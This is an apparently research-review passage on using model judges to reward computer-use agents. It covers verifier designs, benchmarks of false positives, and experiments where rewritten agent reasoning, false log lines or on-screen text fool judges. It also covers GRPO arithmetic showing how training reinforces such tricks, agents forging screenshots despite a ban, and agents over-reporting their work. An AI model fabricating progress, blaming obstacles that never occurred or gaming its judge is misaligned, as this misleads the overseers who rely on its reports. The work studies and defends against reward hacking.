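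A second stage used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, most of them failures that looked like successes. The model misjudged these runs by default but sometimes judged them correctly when it tried several times. The model received a full reward for a correct verdict and almost nothing for a wrong one.

After training, the 9B model accepted 14% of failures as successes, down from 40%. On the hard subset, the share fell from 86% to 42%. But the model also rejected 13% of successes, up from 1%. Sun and colleagues observe that the reinforcement learning stage changed the kind of errors the model made more than the number. A version about four times the size was hardly better.

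The main advantage of OS-Shepherd-9B is its lower cost. A modest training run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, needs 51,200 verdicts. Sun and colleagues estimate that these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

The researchers used agreement among judges to decide which labels were good, but they also found that judges often make the same errors. A failed run that all the strong judges mark as a success would therefore enter the training data as a success. The method also discards the runs on which judges disagree, which are probably the most useful ones for training a new judge.

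In an independent test, Wan and colleagues ran OS-Shepherd-9B on CUAStepBench, their set of 278 deliberately difficult runs, where it had 74% precision and 63% recall. Their own 9B judge had lower precision (69%) but higher recall (81%). A human expert who judged the same runs once, without seeing the labels, reached 80% precision and 84% recall, so about one in five of the runs the expert passed were failures by the benchmark's final labels.

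### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, built the Universal Verifier to judge web tasks. It uses an ordinary model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, within a fixed procedure.

The verifier first writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, from the request alone, before it sees the agent's run. In early versions, one model call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had done. Early rubrics also included criteria that nobody had asked for. One request was to find a concert on one website and songs by its performers on another. The rubric also required ticket prices and links, so it failed an agent that had done the task.

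The criteria should also be independent of each other, so that the agent loses points for a mistake only once. In one run, the agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier took off points for that choice but not for the later search, which the agent carried out properly for Timberlake.

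Next, the verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the few most relevant ones for each. Like Wan and colleagues' judge, it can therefore use a detail from the middle of a run without reading every screenshot at once. Selecting the screenshots took 65 model calls for a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, although many of these calls can run at the same time.

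The verifier scores each run against the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text and then with the screenshots, which take precedence if the two conflict. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the web page it had read gave 2.8%. A separate check looks for side effects that no rubric would anticipate. It caught an agent that put a car part in the shopping cart when the user had only asked for a comparison of delivery costs.

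The result has two parts, a process score and an outcome verdict. The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, excluding criteria that turned out not to apply. The outcome verdict is a judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login page it has no password for can get a full process score and still fail on outcome.

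Training on a process score avoids punishing an agent for a broken website, but it could reward agents for reporting obstacles that don't exist, much as OSWorld's impossible tasks reward agents for giving up. To prevent this, the verifier checks the agent's claims against the screenshots and deducts points if the agent gives up after one failed attempt.

### How the Universal Verifier compares with older judges

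To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, which contains 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and annotators managed by Browserbase labelled the other 106. The researchers compared the verifier with two earlier judges. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, and WebJudge reads the full list of actions and a few relevant screenshots. The table gives errors on the outcome verdict, with in-house results before the slash and Browserbase results after it.

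| Judge | Model | Failures passed | Successes rejected | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

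Rosset and colleagues summarise these results as a fall in false positives from at least 45% with WebVoyager and 22% with WebJudge to almost zero with the verifier. In that comparison, the older judges used their original, weaker models. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager passed 10% of the in-house failures and WebJudge passed 7%, so the newer model accounts for much of the improvement. The verifier's design still seems to matter, because it had fewer false positives than either older judge with the same model and a higher kappa on both sets.

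The 1% false-positive rate is probably optimistic. The researchers developed the verifier over 32 rounds of experiments and measured its progress on the same 140 in-house runs. The reported rates also imply that only about 59 of these runs were failures. Even a verifier that made no mistakes on 59 failures could wrongly pass up to about 5% of failed runs in general.

The Browserbase runs are a fairer test in this respect, but the table uses labels that annotators could revise after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. Against the labels they gave before seeing the verdict, the verifier passed 5% of failures but rejected 62% of successes. Its kappa with those earlier labels was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators working without the verdict. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore depends on labels that the verifier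 influenced.

The verifier's influence on annotators may have improved the labels. Of the 34 outcome labels that changed, 31 changed because the annotator accepted a failure that the verifier had pointed out. One annotator described a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. An annotator can confirm a mistake like that by looking again. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation, and these counts don't distinguish deference from confirmed mistakes.

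On both sets of labels, the verifier rarely passed runs that people considered failures, but it rejected many that they considered successes. This strictness is better for training than the leniency of most judges in OSReward. The process score is less reliable, since it passed 20% of the Browserbase runs that annotators marked as process failures.

### Judging from video

The judges described so far all read some text written by the agent, which may be false. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called ExeVRM that receives the request and a video made of one screenshot per action, but no text from the agent.

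Most of the screen in such videos stays the same from one step to the next, so ExeVRM discards any part of the image that hasn't changed since the last version it kept. It also discards large uniform areas, such as an empty background. This leaves room for high-resolution images in which small text remains readable.

About 23,000 of the training videos show OSWorld attempts by 30 agents, labelled by OSWorld's own scripts. About 30,000 more come from two collections of mostly successful runs. To create failures from these, Song and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write a different request that was plausible on the same screens but that the recorded actions didn't fulfil.

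The 8B version of ExeVRM had 84.7% accuracy and 87.7% recall on its researchers' own benchmark, compared with 75.0% and 66.5% for GPT-5.2. The researchers don't emphasize false positives, but ExeVRM's accuracy and recall imply that it judged 17–20% of failed runs to be successful, if between 30% and 60% of the test runs were successes.

An agent can't mislead ExeVRM with a confident summary in its reasoning, but it might with what it puts on the screen, such as a document that contains the expected total but none of the work. ExeVRM probably doesn't learn much about this from the invented requests, since they pair honest work with the wrong request. It may even learn some of the scripts' errors from the OSWorld labels.

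### Why a low error rate doesn't establish robustness

A state checker can have a low error rate on ordinary runs and still be exploitable. On AgentRewardBench, which includes WebArena runs, scripts passed roughly 4% of failed runs, while BenchJack's exploits passed all 812 WebArena tasks. Both results can be correct because an error rate is an average over the runs in a test set, and an agent that tries to maximise its score produces different runs.

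Reinforcement learning changes the runs in a similar way. Suppose a policy can't yet do a certain kind of task, so every attempt fails. In 99% of attempts it fails in ordinary ways, and the judge passes 1% of those. In the other 1% it ends with a particular false claim, and the judge passes 90% of those. The judge's overall false-positive rate is 1.9%, which looks excellent.

Now suppose that each round of training makes the policy imitate only the attempts that passed. The false claim accounts for 48% of the passes in the first round, so it appears in 48% of the attempts in the second. The false-positive rate rises to 43% in the second round and 89% in the third, although the judge hasn't changed. In practice the rise would be slower, because real updates are smaller and policies also learn from genuine successes. But the rate would still tend to rise whenever the judge passes one kind of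 failure more often than others.

A test set can easily miss the behaviour that starts this process. If the behaviour occurs in one in a hundred failures, a set of 59 failures has a 55% chance of containing no example. A training run with 51,200 attempts would contain hundreds of examples, and could reinforce each one.

OSReward's hard subset is a better guide than its full set to how often a judge will be wrong during training, because training favours failures that look like successes. The best judges passed about 30% of such failures in the subset, and some cheap ones passed nearly all. The runs came from agents that weren't optimising against the judges, though, so the subset can't show how often a judge would be wrong about agents that were. To measure that, researchers would have to collect new runs from a policy trained against the judge and have people label them without seeing the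 judge's verdicts.

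## Experiments that change what a model judge is shown

Researchers can't tell from error rates on ordinary runs which part of the evidence a judge relies on, so they take runs with a known outcome, change one part of what the judge receives, and compare the new verdicts with the old ones. Because the agent's performance stays the same, a consistent change in the verdicts must come from the altered evidence.

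### Rewriting the agent's reasoning

In *Gaming the Judge*, Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the reasoning an agent writes before each action. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning at every step and left the screenshots and actions unchanged. Each rewrite could use only what the agent knew at that step and had to end by announcing the action the agent actually took.

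The researchers tried five kinds of rewriting. The examples below show how each might read in an expenses run where the agent corrects the formula but never exports the PDF.

| Kind of rewriting | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competence boosting | Tone only | "I have corrected the formula exactly as planned." |
| Reflective reasoning | Tone only | "Let me think this through. The formula missed a row, so I extended it." |
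| Progress fabrication | Adds steps or results that never occurred | "The corrected PDF is now on the Desktop." |
| Environment blaming | Adds obstacles that never occurred | "The export window has frozen, so saving the workbook is the best way to finish." |
| Task reinterpretation | Redefines the request | "The user mainly wanted the right total, and the sheet now shows it." |

The test set had 800 runs on 659 web tasks, such as shopping and booking hotels. AgentRewardBench supplied 300 runs with human labels. The researchers collected the other 500 and labelled them with GPT-5. In a check of 50 runs, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all of them, but only two or four were successes, judging by two other models' scores on the same runs. The check is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 recognises failures, but weak evidence that it recognises successes.

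Nine models served as judges, and each received the request, the agent's actions and reasoning, and every screenshot. Invented progress misled them most on average. The next table shows its effect on four of the judges, and the last column shows the rise when the prompt warned the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning.

| Judge | Failures passed, original reasoning | Failures passed, invented progress | Rise | Rise with a warning |
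|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6% | 14% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 23% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 56% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 42% | 78% | 36 points | 32 points |

The increase of "up to 90%" in the paper's abstract is relative, not in percentage points. GPT-4o's false-positive rate nearly doubled. Blaming the environment raised Claude Sonnet 4's false-positive rate by about 8 percentage points, as much as inventing progress did. A confident tone typically added 5–10 points, and a reflective tone had the smallest effect.

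For training, the ratio between the pass rates may matter more than the difference in percentage points. A failed attempt whose reasoning describes invented progress is about twice as likely to pass o4-mini or GPT-4o as the same attempt with its original reasoning. Reinforcement learning normally updates the agent's reasoning along with its actions, so training with either judge would favour the failed attempts that contain false claims.

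In one run, the user wanted a hotel package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2, with breakfast and dinner. The agent clicked March 31 as the arrival date. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the mistake and failed the run. The same judge passed it when shown rewritten reasoning in which the agent claimed to have selected March 30, although the list of actions still included the click on March 31. In another run, the agent searched a cruise website for trips through the Suez Canal and found none. The rewritten reasoning described the search as a thorough check that no such trips existed, and the judge accepted this as a valid result.

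Poor vision doesn't fully explain these errors. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, invented claims of progress still raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 17.5 percentage points.

Khalifa and colleagues produced the misleading text on purpose, so their experiment shows that judges are vulnerable, but not that training would teach an agent to write such text. The effect in training could be smaller, because a policy might never write claims that fit its screenshots so well. It could also be larger, because a policy gets a score for every attempt and can learn which claims work, whereas the rewriting model produced only one version of each run and never saw the judges' verdicts.

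In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave 50 web tasks to two live browser agents, both based on GPT-5-mini. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. Both completed nearly the same share of the tasks, but the judges gave the confident agent much higher success rates. GPT-4o overestimated its true rate by 23 points and GLM-4.1V by 20. Some of that overestimate is probably the judges' ordinary leniency. The confident agent's style, too, came from instructions and wasn't learned from rewards.

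### Warnings, rubrics and more computation

The warning helped every judge in the table, but it helped the weakest one least. Khalifa and colleagues also tried a WebJudge-style rubric, which lists a task's key requirements before the judge reads the run. The rubric made some judges more robust, but less consistently than the warning did.

More computation had a modest effect. With invented progress, taking a majority vote of 32 verdicts instead of 4 reduced the rise in GPT-4o's false-positive rate from 93% to 84%. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000 reduced its rise from 36% to 22%. These must be relative increases, because a rate that starts at 29% can't rise by 93 points. GPT-4o's false-positive rate therefore nearly doubled even with 32 votes, and voting can't correct an error that the judge makes most of the time.

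These repairs also made judges reject more real successes. The strongest ones cut by 30–40% the share of failure verdicts that the rewriting reversed, but they lowered recall by 10–20 points. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the repairs mostly make a judge stricter and don't make it better at telling real progress from invented progress. They didn't test judges trained on misleading examples, which might do better.

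### Tests of newer judges

Most of these judges are now old models. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer ones in a similar way, but on videos rather than computer-use runs.

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, showed judges clips in which a robot was undoing its progress. They added either one false log line saying that the robot was advancing or a neutral line about the camera. Among the clips each judge had originally assessed correctly, the false line changed 32 of 91 verdicts for GPT-6.1 Sol, 17 of 74 for Qwen3.7 Flash, and 16 of 95 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The neutral line changed 0, 3, and 7 verdicts, in the same order.

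With a one-sentence warning that the log might be wrong, GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1 verdict instead of 32. Warnings helped far less in *Gaming the Judge*. But with the warning, Gemini also stopped benefiting from accurate logs.

Zhao and Yang also approximated what a policy might learn by trial and error. They had another model write eight different claims that the robot had finished its task, then tried them in turn until one changed the verdict. They counted a success only if the same claim worked again on a second attempt. The claims succeeded on 37 of 73 clips with Qwen, compared with 7 for unrelated log lines. The claims had no detectable effect on Gemini, even though the simpler false line had changed some of its verdicts.

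In *Don't Read the Log* (2026), Xu tested judges that check whether a generated video shows the requested action. When the clip clearly showed something else, a log claiming success caused no wrong passes. When the person in the clip almost performed the action, the same kind of log led open-weight judges to pass 78–90% of the failures. GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose only from 12% to 14%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 were similarly stable in smaller tests.

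Text therefore seems to matter most when the images are ambiguous, as they often are in the failures that training reinforces. The results also suggest that a strong model isn't robust in every setting. Zhao and Yang ran GPT-6.1 Sol with low reasoning effort and low image detail, which may explain why the log affected it so much more than the GPT models in Xu's study. Developers might choose similar settings to save money.

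### Adding screenshots from the same run

A judge can also miss decisive evidence because it receives too much other evidence. Wan and colleagues tested this on 123 runs from CUAStepBench whose outcome a judge can determine from one screenshot. They always showed the judge that screenshot and added either other screenshots from the same run or images of noise that took up the same amount of input. The judge was CUAJudge, an existing design that reads many images at once, running on the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

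The researchers measured the effect with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge's F1 fell from 68 to 61 as real screenshots were added to its input. When noise images were added instead, F1 stayed level up to eight images and then rose. Input length therefore can't explain the decline, which must come from the content of the added screenshots.

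The extra screenshots also made the judge more lenient. Precision fell from 56% to 45%, while recall rose slightly. For every 100 successful runs it passed, the judge also passed about 79 failed runs without the extra screenshots and 122 with them. This is possibly because most screenshots in a failed run show steps that went well, and these outweigh the one that shows the mistake.

On a long run, such a judge might pass a failure that it would have caught on a short one. A policy could therefore benefit from taking harmless extra steps, but the experiment didn't involve training, so it can't show whether a policy would learn to do this. Limiting the judge to the last few screenshots has a different weakness. If it sees only the last five, a visible mistake drops out of view once the agent has taken enough harmless steps after it.

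More screenshots can still help when the judge doesn't already have the decisive one. In *SEAgent* (2025), a judge trained on whole runs became more accurate as it received more intermediate screenshots, and GPT-4o showed a similar trend. This is compatible with the padding experiment, because more screenshots make the judge more likely to receive the decisive evidence but less likely to read it correctly. The judges of Wan and colleagues and Rosset and colleagues select a few relevant screenshots to try to include that evidence without making it harder to read. The padding experiment tested only one small judge, so the size of the decline may differ for larger models.

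### Hiding the agent's text

The obvious defence against misleading text is to hide it from the judge, as Song and colleagues and ZeroGUI do. Even when agents are not deliberately manipulating the judge, they often report their work too optimistically. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that says it clicked a button it missed and one that says it filled in a spreadsheet cell when it edited the wrong one.

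But reasoning also helps judges understand what an agent did. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the original, honest reasoning, recall fell by up to 13 points and precision barely improved. They suggest that judges couldn't interpret the actions without the reasoning. In these runs, an action could be as cryptic as "click('147')", where the number identifies an element on the page.

One possible compromise is to show the judge the agent's actions but not its reasoning. When Sun and colleagues removed only the reasoning from computer-use runs, judging performance fell by 1.8 points and 11.6% of the verdicts changed. When they removed both the reasoning and the actions, performance fell by 7.2 points and 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Since 6–9% of a judge's verdicts can change when it scores the same runs again, much of the 11.6% may be random variation.

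*Vanguard* (2026) supports the compromise in a related setting, where one model drafts each action and another decides whether to trust it. The system succeeded 66.6% of the time when the judge saw the screen, the previous actions and the proposed action, but 62.5% when it also saw the reasoning behind the proposal. Without the previous actions, the judge gave no benefit. A list of actions is also harder for an agent to falsify than a written account of them, because the software that carries out the actions can record the list. To make the list readable, that software or a separate model could replace each click's coordinates with the name of the button clicked.

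The judge has to see some of the agent's text when the task asks for an answer in words. If the user asks, "What should the total on my expenses sheet be?", the agent's reply is the result. *WebGym* (2026), a training environment for web agents, therefore checks the final reply separately. A model lists every claim in the reply and looks for each one in the screenshots, and a single unsupported claim fails the run. If the agent replies that it couldn't find the information, the model checks that against the screenshots too.

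This check could reject correct answers that the agent worked out itself. If the agent added up the twelve receipts without correcting the formula, the figure 4,310 would never appear on the screen. The check also works poorly for answers like the one about Suez Canal cruises. No screenshot can prove that a website offers no such trips, so the judge has to decide whether the search was thorough enough. The list of pages the agent visited is better evidence of thoroughness than the agent's own description of its search.

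### Altering the screen itself

A judge that reads only screenshots still depends on images the agent helped to create. Khalifa and colleagues chose web tasks because they assumed the agent couldn't manipulate the environment there. On a desktop, an agent could type "Export complete" into a text editor and leave the window open for the last screenshot. No published study appears to have tested this by altering the final screen of a computer-use run without changing the task's outcome.

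The closest experiments use other kinds of images. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025), vision-language models rated how well images matched a text. They often gave higher scores after the researchers manipulated the images, and larger models weren't consistently more robust. *VisualJevBench* (2026) tests the same weakness with 800 images and four questions about each. Its attacks add misleading text, arrows or icons that leave the correct answer unchanged.

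These results may underestimate the problem for computer use. Text added to a photograph is usually irrelevant to what the photograph shows, so a judge can learn to ignore it. On a computer screen, a message such as "Export complete" is often legitimate evidence, and a judge that ignored all such text would reject real successes. Some agents in *WeaveBench* (2026) also forged screenshots on their own, despite an explicit ban.

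## Training runs that compare the reward with a second measure

Researchers can test whether a policy learns to exploit its scorer by training it on that scorer and rating its attempts with a second measure. If the reward rises much faster than the second measure, the policy has probably learned to earn reward without completing the task.

### How false positives affect a training update

Suppose 10% of a policy's attempts succeed, and the judge passes 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. In 100 attempts, it passes 9 of the 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures. Two-thirds of the attempts it rewards are therefore failures.

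For simplicity, this example treats the 100 attempts as one GRPO group. The 27 attempts that pass each get an advantage of +1.64, and the 73 rejected ones each get −0.61. The update therefore reinforces each of the 18 failed attempts that passed as strongly as each of the 9 real successes.

But it also discourages the 72 failures that the judge rejected, so the net effect depends on what the 18 wrongly passed attempts have in common. If a share p of all attempts passes, a behaviour that the judge passes with probability q gets an average advantage of

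(q − p) / √(p(1 − p))

A behaviour therefore becomes more likely if it passes more often than the average attempt, whether or not it does the task.

If the judge's mistakes are random, every kind of failure passes 20% of the time and gets an average advantage of −0.16, while real successes get +1.42. The false positives add noise, but training still pushes the policy toward real successes.

Now suppose that 18 of the failures end with the agent typing "Export complete" into a text editor, and that the judge passes all of these and no other failures. Its error rates are the same as before, but the trick gets an average advantage of +1.64. Real successes get a lower average advantage because the judge rejects one in ten of them, so the policy would learn the trick faster than the task.

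The formula also shows why a weak policy is more likely to learn to fool the judge. A trick that fools the judge one time in ten becomes more common during training when only 5% of attempts pass, but less common when half of them pass.

### The SeekJudge training runs

Wan and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of judges and scripts as rewards. They believe they were the first to train with a model judge in place of a benchmark's own scripts and compare the results. Earlier studies of other judges, including judges that probe the live machine, compared them only with one another or with the untrained policy, or added the judge's score to the script's.

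The researchers used three groups of OSWorld tasks, which concern the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and the operating system (OS) itself. They trained a separate policy for each group, starting from either UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built for computer use, or Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. In each of these six settings, they compared four rewards:

- OSWorld's own scripts.
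- CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots at once and returns pass or fail.
- OS-Themis, which divides the judging among several model agents and also returns pass or fail.
- SeekJudge, their own judge, which returns a graded score.

Each run had 75 updates, with eight tasks per update and eight attempts per task, or 4,800 attempts in total. Chrome had only 23 training tasks, Impress had 24 and OS had 12. The policy therefore attempted each Chrome or Impress task about 200 times and each OS task about 400 times. The runs also omitted the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, so little kept the policy from adapting to whatever its scorer rewarded.

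OSWorld's scripts scored every attempt during training, even when a judge supplied the reward. The next table shows how the two pass rates changed for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the three groups of tasks.

| Reward | Rise in the reward's own pass rate | Rise in the scripts' pass rate | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 0 | 0 |
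| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | −16.9 | −13.9 |

The gap is the reward's pass rate minus the scripts' pass rate. The scripts confirmed only about a sixth of the apparent improvement when CUAJudge was the reward, compared with about two-thirds when the reward was SeekJudge or OS-Themis.

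CUAJudge passed fewer attempts than the scripts when training began, so a developer who compared the two on the untrained policy's attempts would have concluded that CUAJudge was stricter. By the end of training, it was much more lenient than the scripts, although neither the judge nor the tasks had changed. One would expect this if the policy had moved towards the kinds of failure that CUAJudge passes.

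The gap is an inexact measure of gaming because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Part of the 25-point change could have come from CUAJudge rejecting fewer of the attempts that the scripts passed. But the final gap of +17.7 points means that at least 17.7% of all attempts passed CUAJudge and failed the scripts.

Some of those attempts may have been valid work. Scripts often reject correct solutions, and a judge's reward gives a policy no incentive to prefer the ones a script accepts. Wan and colleagues don't report a human review of the disputed attempts, which could have separated valid work from gaming. But their test results suggest that much of the apparent improvement under CUAJudge wasn't real. Averaged over the six settings, policies trained on CUAJudge had lower test success at the end of training than after 15 updates.

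OS-Themis, by contrast, stayed much stricter than the scripts throughout, and the policies trained with it learned little. A small gap between the reward and the second measure therefore doesn't make a scorer good for training unless the policy also improves.

### How independent SeekJudge was of the scripts

The comparison gave SeekJudge an advantage over the other judges. For the training runs, Wan and colleagues fitted the regression that produces SeekJudge's trajectory score to about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policy at tasks from the same three groups. OSWorld's scripts supplied the labels. CUAJudge and OS-Themis were not fitted to such labels, so SeekJudge may agree more closely with the scripts partly because it was.

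In one setting, UI-TARS on Impress, SeekJudge tested a regression that had not been fitted to any attempts by the policy being trained. Test success was 36.5%, compared with 38.8% with the adjusted version and 30.4% with the scripts as the reward. The result in this setting therefore doesn't depend on the adjustment, but SeekJudge didn't repeat the check in the other five settings.

SeekJudge's graded reward also creates a risk that can't be fully seen from a change in pass rate. GRPO rescales score differences within a group, so even when all eight attempts fail, the policy learns from any difference between them. If seven attempts score 0.10 and one scores 0.12, the last one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only success. This is useful if the higher score reflects partial progress, but if it reflects a more convincing false claim, the policy learns to make such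 claims even when the attempt stays well below the pass mark.

The step scores offer some protection, because SeekJudge gives −0.15 to a step that falsely claims completion. But SeekJudge averages the step scores and doubles the result, so one false claim at the end of a 15-step attempt lowers the reward by only 0.02. Averaging does prevent an agent from collecting more reward simply by taking more steps.

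### Results on new tasks

Wan and colleagues tested each policy after every 15 updates on tasks it hadn't trained on: 23 for Chrome, 23 for Impress and 12 for OS. They ran each test three times and averaged the results over all five checkpoints. OSWorld's scripts determined success in every case, including the training success in the last column.

| Reward | UI-TARS: Chrome / Impress / OS | Qwen3-VL: Chrome / Impress / OS | Average test success | Average training success |
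|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 13% / 30% / 26% | 14% / 49% / 27% | 26.5% | 51.4% |
| SeekJudge | 16% / 39% / 29% | 21% / 50% / 24% | 29.8% | 43.9% |
| CUAJudge | 14% / 33% / 26% | 14% / 41% / 21% | 24.8% | 41.6% |
| OS-Themis | 10% / 32% / 25% | 11% / 41% / 25% | 24.1% | 30.2% |

Policies trained with SeekJudge did better than those trained with the scripts in five of the six settings, and by 3.3 points on average, even though the scripts also scored the test, which should have favoured the policies trained with them.

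SeekJudge's advantage over script rewards doesn't seem to come only from its graded scores. With SeekJudge reduced to pass or fail, UI-TARS reached 35.9% test success on Impress, compared with 30.4% with script rewards. A graded score without the step scores gave 33.6%, and adding the step scores raised this to 38.8%.

The evidence for the 3.3-point difference is weaker than it looks. The researchers estimate its standard error at 1.15 points, so the difference is about 2.9 standard errors. But that estimate comes from only three pairs of repeated runs, and with so few pairs, a conventional significance test at the 5% level would require about 3.2 standard errors. The estimate also covers only random variation between runs, and a different set of 58 test tasks could have produced a different ranking.

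Results for a single group of tasks are even less stable. For UI-TARS on OS, the 3.3-point lead over the scripts is 6 more successes in 180 test attempts at the same 12 tasks. In another experiment, when the researchers changed how the training update used SeekJudge's step scores, test success on OS fell by 10.0 points for UI-TARS and rose by 10.3 for Qwen3-VL.

### Overfitting, gaming or noise?

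The policies trained on scripts had the highest training success but did worse than SeekJudge's on new tasks. This could mean that they gamed the scripts, but there are other explanations.

Policies trained on the scripts' verdicts led those trained on SeekJudge's by 7.5 points in training success. Noise can't explain this lead, which is about six standard errors. The lead is unsurprising, because the scripts also measured training success, so only these policies were trained on the measure used to score them. Noise could still explain the lower test success.

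The drop from 51% in training to 27% in testing comes partly from differences between the two measurements. The test tasks may have been harder. In training, the agent chose its actions with some randomness and had at most 15 steps, while in tests it always chose its most likely action and had up to 25 steps.

Overfitting, where a policy learns solutions that work on its training tasks but not on others, is likely here because the policy had hundreds of attempts at each task. It could memorise which menu to open for a particular slide without learning how to find the right menu in general. The policies trained on CUAJudge and SeekJudge also did much better on training tasks than on test tasks, so the drop from training to test isn't specific to script rewards. But test success with script rewards rose steadily throughout training, whereas severe overfitting would normally make it level off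 or fall.

Gaming could produce the same pattern, but only if the tricks were specific to individual tasks. A policy might learn that producing a certain file passes one training task, which would not help on a new task with a different script. A general trick, such as giving up at once on tasks that look impossible, would raise success on both the training and test tasks, so it would look like real improvement in this comparison.

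The scripts' wrong rejections may also have contributed. If they steered the policy towards one of several valid methods, that method may be less useful on other tasks. A judge that accepts any valid method would avoid this. This explanation is plausible because Wan and colleagues found in their human re-check that scripts can be wrong more often than a strong judge.

Overfitting is probably the main cause, since there were so many attempts per task and the other rewards show a similar drop. But these results can't rule out gaming, because the scripts are the second measure for every reward, including the script reward itself, whose gap is therefore zero by definition. Running SeekJudge on the attempts of a script-trained policy would have taken little extra work. If the scripts' pass rate had risen much faster than SeekJudge's, people could have reviewed the attempts on which the two disagreed.

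### Why false positives may hurt more than false negatives

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of using the same judge as a reward. GPT-4o invents tasks from screenshots and Qwen2.5-VL-32B judges the attempts, so the system needs no human-written tasks or scripts. The judge sees every screenshot but none of the agent's text. The researchers query it four times per attempt, and the attempt passes only if all four verdicts are positive.

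To test this design, the researchers labelled a sample of attempts by hand and measured the precision and recall of each version of the judge. They then trained a separate policy with each version and tested the policies with OSWorld's scripts on tasks in Chrome, the email program Thunderbird and the media player VLC. The counts in the table are the smallest that fit the published percentages.

| Version of the judge | Successes passed (of 47) | Failures passed | Precision | Recall | Test success after training |
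|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's text | 35 | 44 | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 29 | 25 | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, unanimous vote | 24 | 15 | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

As the judge became stricter, it missed more real successes, but the policy trained with it performed better. Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more damage than false negatives. They suggest that a positive reward gives the policy information about what to do, while a negative reward gives it little information about what to do instead.

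The GRPO formula supports this for hard tasks. When two of eight attempts succeed, a wrongly passed failure gets an advantage of +1.29, as in the expenses example, but a wrongly rejected success gets only −0.38. Wrong rejections have a larger effect on easy tasks. If all eight attempts succeed and the judge rejects one, that attempt gets −2.65. A strict judge is therefore safest early in training or on difficult tasks, and its wrong rejections do more harm as the policy improves.

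The experiment is suggestive but not conclusive. Each change in the judge raised test success by only 1.6 points. Precision and recall changed together, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of either. Even with the best version of the judge, more than a third of the attempts it passed were failures, yet the policy still improved. This suggests that many of the judge's mistakes were hard to exploit or that training ended before the policy learned to exploit them.

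One result suggests that the policy became overconfident. Full ZeroGUI training raised UI-TARS-7B's success rate from 17.7% to 20.2% on all OSWorld tasks and from 11.3% to 15.8% on the possible ones, which implies that its success on the 30 impossible tasks fell from about 90% to about 70%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge often didn't know the software well enough to recognise an impossible task, and that false positives may have made the policy too confident. Part of the fall could also be harmless, because an agent that gives up readily scores well on impossible tasks without recognising that they are impossible.

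The decline would probably have been larger if the researchers hadn't included invented impossible tasks in the training set. In the smaller experiment on Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC, policies trained with such tasks succeeded on 41% of the impossible test tasks, and policies trained without them succeeded on 22%.

### Rules and a reward model in MobileRL

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileRL*, trained phone agents with both kinds of reward at once. Scripts checked the phone's state for 2,000 tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark. No scripts existed for the 1,103 tasks based on the AndroidLab benchmark, so the researchers trained a vision-language model to judge those attempts. The model judged 86% of 1,000 recorded attempts correctly.

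The average reward rose more smoothly on the AndroidWorld tasks, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the scripts' greater accuracy. But the two sets of tasks also differ in apps and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scorer.

A smooth reward curve isn't good evidence against gaming, because reward will also rise steadily if a policy steadily learns a trick that always passes. The AndroidLab training tasks had no second measure that could have revealed such a trick.

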